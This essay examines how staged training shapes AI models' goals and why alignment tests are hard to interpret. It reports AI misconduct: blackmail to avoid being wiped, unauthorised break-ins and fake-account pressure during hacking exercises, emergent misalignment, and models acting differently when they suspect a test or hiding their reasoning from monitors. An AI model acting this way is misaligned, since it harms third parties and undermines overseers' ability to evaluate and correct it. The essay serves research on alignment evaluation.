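Companies build each AI system in stages, and every stage favours some kinds of behaviour over others, so the resulting systems are not a random sample of all possible ones.

A chatbot starts out as a language model that can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well. The company building it then trains it on examples of a helpful assistant at work, many of them written by older AI models. It then uses reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score the model's attempts at each task. A computer can score code by running it, but advice about a divorce is harder to score, so the company usually relies on a second model trained to imitate human judgements. The company tests the result, tries to fix the faults it finds, and releases the model if it seems good enough. If customers like it, the company will train its successor in much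 the same way.

Developers mostly want a system that is useful and doesn't cause harm or scandal. But they can only score what it does, not why, and the scores can be wrong. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used a scoring model to pick examples of good conduct for Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Those examples improved Claude's conduct less than examples that another model had only checked for misconduct. The researchers think the scoring model was poor at recognizing good conduct in those situations.

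Developers can't always remove a trait from a model by removing the training examples that display it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced some odd traits of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a readiness to blackmail people in a very artificial test, largely to the older "teacher" model that had written the training examples. For some small sets of examples, having a different teacher write the answers removed the traits, but leaving the examples out did not. Nobody knows yet what in the remaining examples passed the traits on.

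### Three grounds for predicting a machine's goals

Even if almost any goal is possible, we may still be able to predict which one a particular machine will have. Bostrom gave three grounds for such a prediction:

- **Competent design.** If the designers know how to give a machine a stable goal, it will have the goal they chose. We can then predict its behaviour from who they are and what they want.
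- **Inheritance.** A machine that somebody copies from a human brain may keep that person's motives, even if it later becomes much more intelligent.
- **Instrumental reasons.** Instrumental convergence lets us predict some of the means a machine will use. Such predictions work better for more intelligent machines, which are more likely to notice what would help them.

Developers do not control today's systems nearly well enough to meet the first ground. The second fits these systems only loosely. Bostrom had brain emulation in mind, and warned that even copying a person's brain could corrupt that person's values. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, which is how Heylighen thinks it absorbs their values, but it is not a copy of any one person. The third ground leaves open whether a machine's final goal includes our welfare.

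Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that in practice engineers produce a machine's abilities and its goals by the same process. The metal strip in a thermostat, for example, makes it act as if it wanted a steady temperature, and also makes it able to keep one. Garfinkel made this argument in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He was questioning a picture often held by people who worry about the first ground, in which engineers make machines more and more intelligent while somebody else has to work out how to give them good goals before it is too late. He accepts that a very capable machine could in principle have a bizarre goal.

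Garfinkel's main example is a house-cleaning robot. If its developers reward it only for reducing dust, it will throw away dusty valuables and rip open cushions for the dust inside. The developers will see this in simulation long before the robot becomes superintelligent, and nobody would buy such a robot. To build one that anyone would call good at cleaning, they first have to find a way to teach it what people want from a clean house. So there may be less of a race between making AI capable and teaching it what people want than is usually assumed.

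This is a good argument about dust, but it depends on somebody noticing the fault. Garfinkel raises this problem himself, using the example of an AI that plans cities. Its plans might be sensible enough for people to use but designed for a slightly wrong goal, and the damage might take decades to appear. He calls this an "unhappy valley". He also grants that someone who wanted to cause destruction might keep using a system that everyone else would abandon.

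The argument also seems weaker for tasks with an answer that a computer can check. A robot that wrecks the sofa has failed at cleaning, but a program that breaks into the wrong computer on its way to the right one may still get full marks on a hacking task. In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises, a task they were very good at. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the break-ins to poor security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

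### Building a bad model on purpose

Biologists study human diseases in mice bred to get them. AI researchers similarly make *model organisms*, AI models deliberately trained to have some fault. They can then study how the fault arises and check whether their methods would find or remove it.

Jan Betley and colleagues got one of the clearest results of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. The examples were not about morality or the future of AI, yet the resulting model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or suggested dangerous activities to people who said they were bored.

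As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same faulty code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. That copy showed almost none of the bad behaviour. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered.

This experiment shows that a narrow bad habit can spoil a model's conduct in general. Like other existence proofs, it doesn't show how often this happens, and companies don't normally train their products on secretly faulty code deliberately. The rate in the experiment also depended on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only about 6 percent of the time on a wider set they had fixed in advance.

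### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists tried to teach sign language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence of creative language. But a chimpanzee that signs all day will sometimes produce a good combination by luck, so we also need to know what other combinations it produced. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed videos of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers.

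Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on scheming AI was repeating these mistakes. They said researchers treated striking anecdotes as evidence of general tendencies, often had no control condition, and lacked a clear theory of what scheming was. They also objected to descriptions that assumed a model had desires and plans.

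The best-known demonstration of that period gives the complaint some support. Anthropic's researchers gave AI models the role of an assistant with access to a company's emails. The emails showed that an employee called Kyle was about to wipe the model and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). A vivid story suits that purpose, but it makes people overestimate how often such things happen.

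Defenders can reply that these experiments are meant to show only that a behaviour can occur, so one well-documented case is enough. Even a rare fault can matter, since a company may run millions of copies of a model. This is a fair defence of the experiments, but it does not justify inferring a tendency from them. To establish a tendency, researchers have to define a set of situations and count how often the behaviour occurs in them.

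AISI later did so with Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

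Nine out of 43 runs is 21 percent, but with so few runs, the long-run rate could easily be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. Another thousand runs would narrow that range only for this exercise, because a model that goes too far when hacking may behave well when helping someone with a tax return.

The choice of what to divide by can matter even more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems without permission. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one incident in 47,000 records. It later searched about 481 million records of all kinds and found those three, a fourth, and no others as serious, a rate of one in 120 million.

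The second rate is over 2,500 times lower, even though the models were no safer, because most of the added records were of situations with little or no opportunity for a break-in. All four incidents also happened in tests from the same outside company, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake, so they are closer to one accident with four victims than to four independent accidents.

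### What carries over from training

The blackmail test has also been used to study what safety training does. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude on it and on two similar dilemmas, in which the model could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. They think Claude had behaved badly because nearly all its safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while in these tests it acted on its own with software tools. In their view, without relevant training, it relied on what it had read about AIs in such situations, and AIs in science fiction often behave badly. In one of the tests, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

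They then gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, several kinds of extra training. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour, averaged over the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of example, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
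| More of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the training looks very little like the tests. It still worked as well as 28 times as much training on near-copies of the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. An AI had rewritten each answer to agree better with Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why, and without this rewriting the rate was 19 percent.

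Training on near-copies of the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests, but not on a separate and broader set of audits. Anthropic had trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly in this way. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, so someone who looked only at that result would have thought the problem was solved, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies across the industry report their scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

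Training on documents about the constitution, together with made-up stories about AIs that behave admirably, also helped. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least when that training was about avoiding harm.

These results are encouraging, and unlike the animal evidence they concern machines, but they measure only conduct. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they hadn't fully taken on the character that the training described. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, so it's unclear how well the methods work on much more capable ones.

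Chen, Wen and Kirchner report another hopeful result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best of these methods reduced the faults, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not worked on, to longer audits, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse. Anthropic cautions that the audits only approximate real life, and that nobody checked whether the improvement would last through a lot of further training on other tasks.

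Lindsey, who leads a team that studies the inner workings of AI models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments, which show that some training carries over to some new situations. Lindsey's point is that developers can't count on it.

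### When the model suspects a test

When an AI model works out that it is being tested, its behavior can be a poor guide to how it acts elsewhere. Speed cameras have a similar problem, because drivers slow down near them.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20 percent of trials, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 5, or 4 percent. Suppose its successor has the same habits but is better at spotting tests, and suspects them in 90 percent of trials. The measured rate falls to 0.5 percent. This looks like an eightfold improvement, but both models still misbehave 5 percent of the time in real use if they take real situations to be real.

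Suspicion could also push the rate up, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction has less reason to hold back. People likewise do things in video games that they would never do in real life. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The blackmail test may have the same problem if, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect, Claude treated it as the opening of a dramatic story. So a measured rate could be too high or too low, and we can't tell which without knowing how suspicion affects the model.

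One remedy is to discard the trials in which the model writes that it may be in a test. But a model can suspect this without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model.

Researchers can also intervene inside the network. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of AI, describes how Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they suppressed internal activity associated with suspecting a test, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This is fairly direct evidence that suspicion had been improving its scores, though interfering with a network can have other effects.

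Even if a model never suspected it was being tested, there would be a gap in the evidence. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes safe situations from those in which an AI could really succeed in escaping human control. The second kind matter most, but researchers can't responsibly put a model in a real one to see what happens. They can only observe models in safe situations and have to hope that their conduct carries over.

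### A low risk and a poor reason for confidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that would affect their conduct everywhere. It bases this on experience with the company's earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and test results. The company also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they grow.

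Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did.

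METR worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so it checked the argument but did not test the models again. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but made no cuts, and METR's conclusions stayed the same.

A low risk of catastrophe can be very weak evidence of benevolence. If there is a 10 percent chance that a model would try to seize power, and a 0.1 percent chance that it would succeed if it tried, the risk is 1 in 10,000. If a later model has the same motives but a 10 percent chance of success, the risk is 1 in 100. METR's main reason for reassurance therefore gets weaker as models become more capable, unless their conduct also improves.

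### Do more capable models behave better?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined many models' scores on ordinary tests of ability into a single measure of capability, then checked how closely scores on various safety tests followed it. Several followed it closely, including tests of moral judgement and of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Others, such as a test of how ruthlessly a model behaves in text adventure games, did not. They warned that a company could pass off ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

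Their results fit the distinction between knowing about morality and caring about it. To learn whether a more capable model behaves better, we have to look at tests in which the model can identify what is right but has some reason to do otherwise.

On tests of that kind, conduct has sometimes improved and sometimes worsened as models have become more capable. Claude Opus 4 was larger and more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, but more prone to blackmail and similar misconduct. The still more capable Opus 4.5 scored zero for misconduct on those tests, after Anthropic had changed its safety training. The later Mythos 5 behaved much worse in AISI's hacking exercise than a zero on the earlier tests might have suggested. The tests differ too much to place all these models on one scale, but they show no sign that good conduct comes automatically with intelligence.

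The newest comparison is hard to interpret for the reasons METR and Carlsmith would lead us to expect. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they more often realised they were being tested.

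Even if models behaved steadily better as they became more capable, this would not show that intelligence makes them kinder, because developers improve safety training over the same period. Today's models also learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they are not independent cases.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thought most language models of the time were pretty well aligned. Given a choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what an average human would, Hubinger would probably have picked Claude. Hubinger was still very worried about future models. These views are consistent because the favorable one was only about systems that people had already used for months.
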